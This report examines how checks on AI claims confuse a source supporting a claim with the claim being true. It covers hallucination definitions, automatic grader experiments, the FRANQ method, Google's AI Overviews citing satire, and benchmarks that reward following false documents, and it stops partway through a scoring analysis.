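# Supported or True: What Checks on AI Claims Measure

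## Three questions to ask of a claim

Much of what language models write consists of factual claims, such as the summary of a report, the answer to a medical question, or the holding of a court case. People commonly check a claim by comparing it with a document that should support it, or by finding out whether it is correct. The two checks usually agree. When they disagree, anyone who measures support but reports correctness, or the reverse, misleads the reader. This happens often in research on language models.

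*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model-written summaries in which human annotators marked the errors, includes a small example. A passage contains the statement that water has a smell, and a model writes that water is odorless. The model's sentence is true but contradicts the passage. If the model had written "water has a smell", the sentence would have matched the passage but been false. If the passage also contained the statement that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, "Water contains hydrogen" would be both supported by the passage and true, while "Water boils at 40 °C at sea level" would be neither.

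### Support, truth and use

A source supports a claim if the source, assumed to be accurate, gives sufficient grounds for the claim. The checker therefore does not ask whether the passage is right about the smell of water. Support depends on which source the claim is checked against, so "water is odorless" would go from unsupported to supported if a chemistry textbook replaced the passage.

A source can fail to support a claim either by contradicting it or by leaving it open. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with news about vaccines. If an article says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the summary contradicts the article. If an article on a COVID-19 vaccine does not mention China and the summary adds that China has begun clinical trials, the article neither confirms the addition nor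 rules it out. Both claims are unsupported, but a reader who trusts the article has reason to think only the first is false.

A claim is true if the world is as the claim describes it, whatever any source contains. Here swapping the passage makes no difference.

The third property is whether the model used a source, or a reason that it gives, which means that the source or reason causally influenced what the model wrote. A rough test is to remove the source and see whether the output changes. Without the line about hydrogen and oxygen, the model would probably still write that water contains hydrogen, because it learned this in training. Without the line about the smell, the claim that "water has a smell" would probably disappear. Comparing the finished claim with the passage cannot show whether the model used the passage, because the words match equally well in both cases. A model can also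 cite a page that it did not use to produce the claim. This is called a post-rationalised citation, and the page may still support the claim.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Research papers usually call support "faithfulness" or "groundedness", and truth "factuality". Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used the terms this way in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of programs that summarise news articles. A summary was faithful if the article backed everything in it, and factual if anything it added was also correct.

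Ji and colleagues kept the same distinction between faithfulness and factuality, but their survey shows how easily the two can become the same thing. Some researchers take the input document as the standard of fact, so what they call factuality is faithfulness. In work on question answering, researchers often treated world knowledge as the "source", which turns faithfulness into factuality. Someone comparing two papers by their vocabulary alone could easily confuse what each one measures.

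In research on explaining models' decisions, "faithfulness" has another meaning, which does not require a source document. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's decision. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with the model's explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect how the model reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

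Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a deliberately useless explainer. It highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because they would see sensible-looking highlights only when the answer was correct. The highlights would still reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval of an explanation nor users' success with it is evidence of faithfulness as they define it. Correct answers aren't evidence of it either, because a wrong answer can come with an accurate account of how the model reached it.

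In this report, stated reasoning has process faithfulness if it describes the considerations that produced the answer. An explanation can lack this property even if the model used every reason it gave. Suppose a model gives two reasons for rejecting a loan application, both of which influenced it, but leaves out a third that decided the matter. Its explanation lacks process faithfulness because it omits the deciding reason.

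### How "hallucination" came to cover both faults

Ji and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it was a positive term for a program filling in the missing detail in a blurred image. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) follows the word from there into machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence, and then into summarisation. Maynez and colleagues applied it to any part of a summary that the article does not support. They therefore had to add a category, "factual hallucination", for information that is correct but absent from the article.

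Later models answered questions without a source document, and researchers began to use "hallucination" for fluent statements that are wrong about the world. The older sense, content that the source does not support, is still in use. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, starts from "plausible yet nonfactual content", while *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) includes content that is either factually incorrect or not grounded in the provided context. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) first presents the factual sense as the usual one, then adopts a definition based on support from the model's training data.

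Liu and colleagues illustrate the result with Sherlock Holmes. A model receives a passage that places Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would probably count this reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering probably would not, because it is true. If a company announces that a new technique cuts hallucinations by 40%, readers need to know which definition of hallucination it used to tell what has improved.

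There are two opposing proposals for making the term "hallucination" clearer. Liu and colleagues would keep it broad and require every evaluation to declare what it treats as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) would narrow it to output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data, and treat factual error as a separate problem. In one of its examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is wrong, because the Paris Games had taken place by then, but it is consistent with the training data, so by this definition it is not a hallucination. Either proposal would be an improvement, but the plain words "unsupported" and "false" serve the same purpose with less argument over definitions.

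The order of models in a ranking can depend on which property is checked. FaithBench classes a hallucination as benign if the passage does not support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic does. About 21% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a benign addition as their worst fault. On the same summaries, the model came fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations were counted, and joint seventh when benign and questionable ones were counted too. The exact ranks deserve little weight, because the benchmark contains only summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, and the annotators often disagreed about what was benign.

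### A hundred claims

How much the difference matters depends on how many claims fall into each combination. In an invented example, a model answers from a set of documents and makes 100 claims.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Unsupported | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

A user who accepts only the claims that the documents support accepts 80 claims, 10 of them false, and rejects 20, 15 of them true. The check removes a third of the false claims (5 of 15) but also about 18% of the true ones (15 of 85). A user who believed every claim would be right 85% of the time, compared with 87.5% (70 of 80) for the claims accepted using the check.

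In this example, support is weak evidence of truth. A true claim has a 70 in 85 chance of being supported, about 82%, and a false one has a 10 in 15 chance, about 67%. Learning that the documents support a claim therefore multiplies the odds that it is true by only about 1.2.

Rejecting unsupported claims loses little when most of them are false. When Maynez and colleagues tested four summarisation programs on 500 BBC articles, over 90% of the information the programs added from outside the article was wrong. At that rate, rejecting the 20 unsupported claims in the bottom row of the table would discard only one or two true ones. But these programs dated from 2020 and contained little factual knowledge. The same dataset includes one-sentence summaries by the journalists, and annotators found unsupported content in 77% of those, against 73% to 79% for the programs. The researchers presumed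 the journalists' summaries were factual and did not check them. The test of support therefore scored the journalists about the same as the programs, even though the journalists were adding things they knew and most of the programs' additions were wrong.

Throwing out unsupported claims therefore discards more true ones when the writer knows more, and current models know far more than those of 2020. The 10 supported falsehoods, by contrast, come from the documents, and a model that copied its sources perfectly would reproduce every error in them.

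### Justified, true and lucky

Philosophers distinguished the grounds for a belief from its truth long before computer programs existed. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes jurors whom a skilled speaker persuades of something that only an eyewitness could know. If they happen to reach the right verdict, they have a true belief but not knowledge. A natural fix is to require good grounds as well. This gives the definition that Gettier (1963) attacked in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*: a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it.

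Before presenting his two cases, Gettier noted that a person can be justified in believing something false. Both cases depend on this point, which is the philosophical version of a supported falsehood.

In the first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, but few people would say that he knew it.

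In the second case Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or his friend Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, and Brown, by sheer coincidence, is in Barcelona. Again the belief is justified and true, and again by luck. (Had Smith simply guessed that Brown was in Barcelona, he would have had the opposite combination to a justified falsehood, a true belief with no grounds at all.)

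The coin case works almost the same way with documents. In this version, a memo names Jones as the successful candidate and records that he has ten coins in his pocket. A model reads the memo and writes that the successful candidate has ten coins in his pocket. The memo supports the claim, the claim is true, and the model used the memo, so the answer to all three questions is yes. But the claim is right only by accident, since the memo names the wrong man and would mislead a reader who checked it for the new employee's name.

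The parallel between justification and support fails in one respect. Smith is justified partly because he has reason to trust the president of the company, whereas a document can support a claim even if no one should trust the document.

### "Verifiability, not truth"

Wikipedia is the best-known human institution to have made support its rule. An earlier version of its verifiability policy set the threshold for inclusion at "verifiability, not truth". Editors have since moved the phrase to a footnote, but an editor who is sure of a fact still may not add it until a reliable source has published it. The editor who adds material bears the burden of proof. The standard is stricter than support as defined above, because the information must be explicitly present in the source. Editors may not combine sources to reach a new conclusion, even if the inference is sound.

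The reasons were practical. In MIT Technology Review's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* (2008), the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel pointed out that Wikipedia had no way to tell an expert from a vandal. Larry Sanger, who helped found the site, told him that volunteers began adding references more to settle points among themselves than to help readers. Strangers on the internet can't see whether a contributor is an expert, but they can all look up the same book. Garfinkel thought the arrangement worked, on the whole. He cited studies that had found the articles remarkably accurate, and he used the site daily.

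His objection was that the policy swaps one authority for another. Many publications check no facts at all, and others check by calling the subject of the article. He also described the case of Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist whom Wikipedia kept listing as a film director. Lanier had made one short experimental film. He corrected the entry several times, but each time someone changed it back because his knowledge of his own career was not a published source. The correction stayed after Lanier complained about the problem in an essay for the website Edge, which gave editors a source to cite.

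Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012) recounts how the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse tried in 2009 to correct Wikipedia's article on the Haymarket trial of 1886, which claimed that the prosecution had offered "no evidence" linking any of the defendants to the bombing. Messer-Kruse cited verbatim testimony from the trial. Other editors reversed his changes within minutes, first for lacking reliable sources and then under the "undue weight" rule, which bars an article from giving a minority view as much room as a more popular one. He tried again two years later, after writing a book on the trial, and the edit lasted five minutes. According to Seton Hall University's *Does Wikipedia Tell the Truth?*, one editor explained that if 99 historians wrote that the sky was green in 1880 and one wrote that it was blue, Wikipedia would record blue as a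 minority interpretation. The "no evidence" claim stayed in the article until after Messer-Kruse published an essay about the dispute in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*.

Wikipedia's volunteers were uneasy about the slogan too. *Verifiable but not false*, an essay by contributors, rejects the reading that the project does not care about truth. Their *Verifiability, and truth* goes further and holds that content must both be verifiable and conform to known facts. In practice, the policy always required more than support from any source. It restricts editors to sources with a reputation for fact-checking, in an attempt to keep supported falsehoods rare. That works as long as those sources are right. If Messer-Kruse was right about the Haymarket case, the reputable sources were wrong, and the rule protected their error.

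### Two texts are enough

Wikipedia's volunteers chose support as their standard because strangers could check it, and researchers who evaluate language models have much the same motive. To decide whether a passage supports a claim, a checker needs only the passage and the claim. The checker doesn't need to know anything about water, and the answer will be the same in ten years. Deciding whether the claim is true requires access to the world, or to something that can stand in for it, which Bang and colleagues call an external oracle. They note that an oracle can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. Its answer can also go out of date, as it did for the model that named Tokyo.

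The difference shows in how Maynez and colleagues organised their annotators. For the judgement of support, each annotator received an article and a one-sentence summary. For the judgement of truth, the annotators also had Wikipedia and Google Search, because the article was no help with a claim that it neither backed nor contradicted. They had to look up, for instance, whether a Conservative politician named Zac Goldwin had ever existed. (He had not; the article was about Zac Goldsmith.)

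Checking support is still not easy. Most of the FaithBench annotators were specialists in this task, and before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement could be as low as zero on the scale the researchers used. But because the task needs only two texts, a program can attempt it. An entailment check is a program that decides whether one text follows from another, which is also called natural language inference. Maynez and colleagues trained one and compared its scores with their annotators' judgements, using a correlation on which 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. The scores correlated at 0.431 with judgements of support and at only 0.264 with judgements of truth. Better programs have followed, but Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that an entailment check that sees only the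 source and the claim cannot tell an unsupported truth from a falsehood.

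## Automatic graders that mark true statements as hallucinations

Researchers who test language models need labels for thousands of answers, so they typically use a grader, a program or another language model that decides whether an answer contains a hallucination. The labels determine which models and detection methods look good. If a grader checks only whether answers are supported, but its users treat its labels as judgments of truth, they will count correct but unsupported answers as errors.

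### From an answer to a label

A full grading pipeline splits an answer into claims, compares each claim with a reference, and combines the results into a label. One question in a test by Valjakka and colleagues was which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer was "Melbourne". A model's 19-word reply named Melbourne and added that it is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria.

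Splitting this reply produces two claims, one about the river and one about the capital. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used the model GPT-4o to split answers into claims. They instructed it to put a single fact in each claim and to make each claim understandable without the rest of the answer. Many graders instead assess the whole answer at once.

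The simplest way to compare an answer with a reference is to count shared words. ROUGE-L, a standard score of this kind, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. In its usual form, it divides twice the length of that sequence by the combined length of the two texts. The 19-word reply shares one word with the one-word reference, so it scores 2/20, or 0.10. Suppose another reply were "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland". This is false, because the capital of Queensland is Brisbane, but the reply has only five words and also shares one with the reference, so it would score 2/6, or 0.33. Valjakka and colleagues list several published tests of hallucination detectors that used ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, the true reply would count as a hallucination and the false one would not.

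An entailment check compares meaning instead of wording. It estimates the probability that the answer follows from the reference, and the researcher sets the probability needed to pass. A strict check should reject the true reply that mentions Victoria, because nothing about Victoria follows from "Melbourne".

A language-model grader receives the question, the reference, the answer and written instructions. It is the most flexible of these graders, because the instructions can include any rule and the model can draw on what it learned in training. This flexibility also makes it hard to know which rule it actually applied.

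At the last step, graders usually flag an answer if any claim in it fails, so longer answers are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of good claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 64% of flawless answers that contain 20 claims.

### Two rules for one label

Valjakka and colleagues set out two rules for labeling an answer a hallucination. Under the support rule, a grader flags an answer if it contains any claim that the reference does not entail. Under the truth rule, the grader flags an answer if any claim in it contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable detail that is false. The replies below show where the rules give different labels. All but the first two replies are invented.

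| Reply (reference: "Melbourne") | Support rule | Truth rule |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Pass | Pass |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Flag | Pass |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | Flag | Flag |
| Sydney | Flag | Flag |

The rules disagree only about the correct answer with a true addition. A model that explains its answers will produce many of these.

The truth rule tests truth imperfectly. A claim that contradicts the reference fails even if the reference is wrong, so "water is odorless" would still fail against a passage that says water has a smell. Vague falsehoods pass, because the rule covers only specific details. A reply of "I am not sure" also passes, because it asserts nothing false.

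### Nine hundred answers

To measure how much the choice of rule matters, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from three public sets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered every question, giving 900 answers.

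One annotator labelled all 900 answers by the truth rule, using the reference first, then Wikipedia or a web search when the reference did not settle a claim. This annotator passed 499 and flagged 401. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

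Seven language models then graded the same answers under different prompts. The support prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support, and it barred the use of outside knowledge. The truth prompt stated that a claim absent from the reference is not necessarily contradicted by it, and that correct additions are not hallucinations. The table adds up the results for the three models that wrote the answers. A false alarm is a flag on an answer that the main annotator passed, and a miss is the reverse.

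| Grader | False alarms, support prompt | Misses, support prompt | False alarms, truth prompt | Misses, truth prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

GPT-5.4 produced the most extreme result on the 300 answers by Mistral-7B. Under the support prompt, it missed no false answers but raised false alarms on 144 of the 147 answers the annotator had passed, and its kappa with the annotator was 0.02. Under the truth prompt, it raised 40 false alarms and missed 17 false answers, and kappa rose to 0.62.

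Claude Opus 4.7's results on the same 300 answers hardly changed, going from 28 false alarms and 18 misses to 24 and 20. Valjakka and colleagues do not identify the reason. Read literally, the support prompt requires a grader to flag the reply about Victoria, and GPT-5.4 seems to have read it that way. Opus 4.7 apparently let many true additions pass, which made it better than GPT-5.4 at grading truth under that prompt but possibly worse at grading support. The study's data can't show whether it was worse, because none of the human labels follow the support rule. Many of GPT-5.4's 144 false alarms may be correct under that rule.

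The truth prompt did not always help. Llama-3-8B became so lenient that it missed 260 of the 401 answers that the annotator had flagged. It made fewer errors in total than under the support prompt, but more on the answers by two of the three models. All seven graders had applied the truth rule correctly to six simple practice cases, so passing such a check is weak evidence that a small model will grade realistic answers well.

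For the entailment check, Valjakka and colleagues used a model trained for the task, which takes no prompt, and required an entailment probability of at least 0.5 to pass an answer. The check flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had passed. False alarms made up over 98% of the check's errors for each answering model. Even when the researchers used the human labels to pick the best threshold, 0.01, agreement with the annotator stayed modest. ROUGE-L, with thresholds chosen on separate parts of the data, erred more often in the other direction, missing 195 false answers and raising 63 false alarms.

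### Removing the true additions

Besides using a different rule, the truth prompt was longer than the support prompt and contained a decision tree. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a structured version of the support prompt and a short version of the truth prompt, and had GPT-5-mini grade all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. Changing the rule from support to truth raised kappa by 0.31 with short prompts and by 0.43 with structured ones. Adding structure to the truth prompt raised it by only about 0.03, so nearly all of the improvement came from the rule.

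A further experiment tested whether true additions cause the false alarms. Both annotators had passed 140 answers, and the researchers had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to the part that answered the question. The model could delete words but not add or change any. People checked the results and discarded two, leaving 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

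GPT-5-mini then graded both versions under the support prompt. It flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). The answer about Melbourne was one of 45 that it flagged in full but passed when shortened. Only 4 answers changed in the other direction. True additions therefore account for over half of the false alarms in this sample. They may account for some of the rest too, since the people who checked the shortened answers did not check whether every addition had been removed.

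The size of the effect depends on the set-up. The references were only a few words long, which leaves almost any explanation unsupported. A grader with a full article as its reference would have fewer true additions to reject. The answering models were small, and better models would probably produce more true additions and fewer false ones. The main results rest on one annotator's labels. Of the 900 answers, 258 stopped mid-sentence because they reached a length limit, and the graders agreed less with the annotator on these. Under the truth prompt, GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.80 on complete answers and 0.53 on truncated ones.

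### Equal scores, different errors

Two graders can disagree even when both use the right rule. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five graders that all decide whether a document fully supports a claim. The paper calls them "factuality metrics", although they test support. The researchers used 11 collections of claims with human labels, which they divided into 14 datasets.

The two best graders, GPT-4-turbo and a smaller specialised model called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had almost the same balanced accuracy, at 76.2% and 77.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a grader accepts supported claims and how often it rejects unsupported ones. But on 5 of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims that either grader flagged were flagged by both. On one dataset of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported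 ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B did nearly the reverse. A developer who read the flagged claims to diagnose a model's problems could reach different conclusions depending on the grader.

Godbole and Jia traced some of the errors to wording. The graders tended to accept unsupported claims that copied many words from the document, and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied the most wording. Some graders also compare the claim with only one piece of a long document at a time, so they can reject a claim that correctly combines facts from distant pages. A careful writer who restates and connects material would do worse on these graders than one who copies it.

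Errors grew when the researchers combined labels for single claims into labels for whole answers. On one set of summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the rate of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points and the rate of summaries with at least one unsupported claim by up to 29.8.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of graders, including word-overlap scores, entailment checks and GPT-4, and found that most correlated only weakly with one another. GPT-4 came closest to human labels on average. Two other graders appeared to perform reasonably well on two sets of dialogues because they flagged every response as a hallucination, and most of the responses were hallucinations. Some models in the study often declined to answer, which raised their scores with some graders and lowered them with others.

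These results concern graders from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones are probably more accurate. But a single accuracy figure can still mislead, because two graders can have the same accuracy while making opposite mistakes. Godbole and Jia recommend checking a grader against human labels in each new domain before relying on it. Those labels must follow the rule the grader is meant to apply, or a grader that applies the wrong rule can score well.

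### Estimating truth with and without support

A support score still carries some information about truth. Fadeeva and colleagues built a method called FRANQ that uses this information without treating every unsupported claim as false. They designed it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents for a question and gives them to the model, which answers from them. The method starts from an identity that holds for any claim:

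P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

The vertical bar means "given that the claim is". For the 100 invented claims in the previous section, the formula gives 0.80 × 0.875 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.85, which is the share of true claims in that table.

For long answers, FRANQ gets the probability of support from AlignScore, a program trained to rate how well a text backs a claim. For the supported case, FRANQ uses the probability that the model assigned to the claim's words as it wrote them, with the documents in its input. For the unsupported case, it removes the documents, runs the same words through the model again and uses the new probability. The reasoning is that an unsupported claim must have come from the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from training alone. For short answers, FRANQ replaces both word probabilities with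 measures of how much the model's answers vary over several attempts at the same question.

Raw scores of this kind are not reliable probabilities, so the main version of FRANQ adjusts them using claims whose truth is known, with separate adjustments for supported and unsupported claims. Suppose a claim then has a 10% chance of being supported, a 90% chance of being true if it is supported and an 80% chance of being true if it is not. FRANQ gives it a score of (0.10 × 0.90) + (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.81, while a grader that equated support with truth would give it 0.10.

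To test the method on long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues instructed four small models to draw equally on the documents and on their own knowledge. The models made many unsupported claims, probably more than an ordinary RAG system would. GPT-4o, with access to web search, then labelled each claim as true, false or unverifiable. Its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time, so people rechecked every claim in those two groups. An automatic grader can therefore raise many false alarms even when it checks for truth and can search the web.

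The researchers scored each method by how well it ranked false claims above true ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of claims that are false. On Llama 3B's long answers, the main version of FRANQ scored 0.140, compared with 0.117 for the best standard measure of the model's uncertainty and 0.075 for AlignScore alone. With Llama 8B, one standard measure beat FRANQ by 0.102 to 0.081.

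FRANQ had the highest average score across four sets of short-answer questions for all four models tested. It was far ahead of AlignScore, but its lead over the best standard measure was small. For Llama 3B, FRANQ scored 0.631, AlignScore 0.415 and the best standard measure 0.629. For the other three models, FRANQ led the best standard measure by between 0.007 and 0.029. These results are strong evidence against using support alone to find false answers, but much weaker evidence that splitting the estimate in two works better than a good uncertainty measure.

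FRANQ's advantage over AlignScore was largest when the documents were wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors, such as altered dates and names. AlignScore fell to −0.03, while FRANQ scored 0.48, on a measure of how well a score identifies answers to discard, where 0 is no better than chance. But for this test, the researchers changed FRANQ's estimate for supported claims to the probability with the documents removed, because that worked best. A user would need a reason to distrust the documents before making the same choice.

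### Benchmarks with a document and without one

A support label is the right target when the user wants to know what a document contains. Someone who asks for a summary of a company's annual report needs the revenue figure that the company stated, even if an auditor later corrects it. A summary that gave the corrected figure without saying so would misrepresent the report, even though the figure is accurate. Valjakka and colleagues exclude summarising and RAG from their criticism of support labels because support is often the intended target there. In RAG, the right target depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks a medical question usually wants a correct answer, regardless of which pages the system retrieved.

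FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind (2024), tests whether a supplied document supports a model's responses. Each of its 1,719 examples consists of instructions, a document and a user's request. Three language-model graders first reject responses that do not properly address the request, which prevents a model from scoring well with safe but useless replies. They then check whether the document supports the response. The result was originally called a "Factuality score", but a response that accurately repeated an error in the document could earn full marks.

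In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published a suite that combines an updated version of this benchmark with three others, which test what models know from training, how well they use web search, and how accurately they answer questions about images. According to VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling*, the research paper distinguishes "contextual factuality" (grounding in supplied data) from "world knowledge factuality". The headline score nevertheless averages all four parts. Gemini 3 Pro led the 15 models with 68.8%, ahead of its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1%. On the grounding part, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%. The overall ranking would have misled someone choosing a model to summarise documents.

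AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks models factual questions without giving them a document and scores their answers. The firm takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and defines its "hallucination rate" as the share on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know.

These hallucinations are false statements, since the model has no document to contradict or go beyond. The hallucination rate is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose two models each give 6 false answers to 100 questions, but one answers 90 correctly and the other 40. The first has a hallucination rate of 60% (6 of 10) and the second a rate of 10% (6 of 60).

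## Retrieval when the document is wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents to use when it answers. This corrects many of the mistakes the model would make from memory, but the model may then repeat mistakes in the documents.

A RAG system splits its documents into short passages in advance. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), for example, splits 2,642 pages of a wiki about the video game Minecraft into 11,612 passages. When a question arrives, a search program ranks the passages by how well their wording and meaning match it. The system puts the best few (five in *DeclineCraft*) into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

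In a basic system, none of these steps checks whether a passage is true. The search ranks pages by relevance, and the most relevant page may be a joke. If the model accurately reports what the page says, the answer is supported but false, and an entailment check would pass it.

An outdated page can have the same effect. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If a model is asked who holds the office today and copies that name, its answer is false but supported by the passage. The successor's name, recalled from training, would be correct but unsupported.

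### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, written answers that appear above ordinary search results, to all its users in the United States. Strange answers soon spread online. Fortune (2024) quoted a pizza-making suggestion to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" and a claim that "eating the right rocks can be good for you". Popular Science's *Google's AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don't.)* traced the glue suggestion to a decade-old joke on Reddit. The claim about rocks apparently came from a satirical article in The Onion.

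Google explained in *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of that month, that the feature shows only information backed up by top web results and therefore generally does not "hallucinate". If hallucination means unsupported content, the two answers were not hallucinations, because each had a source. Hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat before, and few serious pages addressed the question. The overview, in Google's words, "faithfully linked" to a copy of the satire that a geological software company had republished on its website, so blocking The Onion's own site would not have excluded that copy.

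Google responded by limiting satire and user-written content in the answers, and by showing no overview for nonsensical questions. These changes affect which pages reach the model and whether it answers, but they don't specify what it should do when a bad page gets through. A language model of 2024 could almost certainly have answered without retrieval that people should not eat rocks.

### Tests that reward opposite answers

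Researchers have tested what models do with false documents, but they disagree about which answer to count as correct. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) took about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school science and had a language model write a passage supporting a wrong option for each. One question is why a tree branch floats on water. The passage describes iron-like compounds in wood, and "wood is magnetic" is scored as correct. "Wood is buoyant" is marked wrong because the instructions tell the model to use only the information in the passage.

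Without a passage, GPT-4o chose the true answer to 96.3% of the questions. With the passages, it chose the false answer, which was scored as correct, only 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues call this a significant gap in faithfulness.

False passages are a good test of whether a model uses a document and stays within it. If a model answers that wood is magnetic, it almost certainly got that from the passage, whereas a true answer may come from memory. But a model that scores high on this test gives many false answers.

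*FIDES* (2026), a method for handling conflicts between documents and a model's memory, applies a similar standard. Its test data includes only questions that the model answers correctly without a document, paired with passages edited to support a different answer. In one case, the model answers Winston Churchill from memory, the edited passage names Sir Anthony Eden, and Eden counts as the faithful answer.

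*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) instead scores answers by whether they are true. It uses 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. Each question comes with a document containing the answer, and the study also tests versions of these documents altered by varying amounts. A model earns credit for rejecting a wrong document and for accepting a right one that corrects its own error, so it cannot do well by ignoring all documents.

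When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, the model gave the document's answer 61% of the time and its own 33% of the time. Claude Opus did better, giving the document's answer 31% of the time and its own 59% of the time. When only the document was right, both models gave the document's answer about 90% of the time.

Models resisted large errors more often than small ones. In one example, a document gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation as 30 mg. When Wu and colleagues changed the figure to 45 mg, GPT-4o repeated it, but when they changed it to 300 mg, GPT-4o gave the same answer it had given without a document, 20 mg, which was also wrong.

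GPT-4o followed false documents too rarely by FaithEval's standard and too often by ClashEval's. Training a model to do better on one test would probably make it do worse on the other. Neither test has an obvious way to score a model that reports what the document says but disputes it.

### How often the documents are right

Whether to follow the retrieved documents depends on how often they are right. Pham and Tran (2026) analyze this decision with a simple model in *Don't Pick a Winner*. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1, and declining to answer 0. They multiply average scores by 100, so a reported score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. They call the retrieved material "context" and use π for the share of contexts that are right, counting only those that give an answer.

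A fixed rule is one that does not take π into account. If it averages S(1) on right contexts and S(0) on wrong ones, its overall score is:

π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

This is a straight line when plotted against π. Suppose one rule follows the context and scores +70 on right contexts and −65 on wrong ones, while another relies mainly on the model's memory and scores +40 and −8.

| Share of contexts that are right | Follow the context | Memory first |
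|---|---|---|
| 10% | −51.5 | −3.2 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 16.0 |
| 66% | 24.1 | 23.7 |
| 90% | 56.5 | 35.2 |

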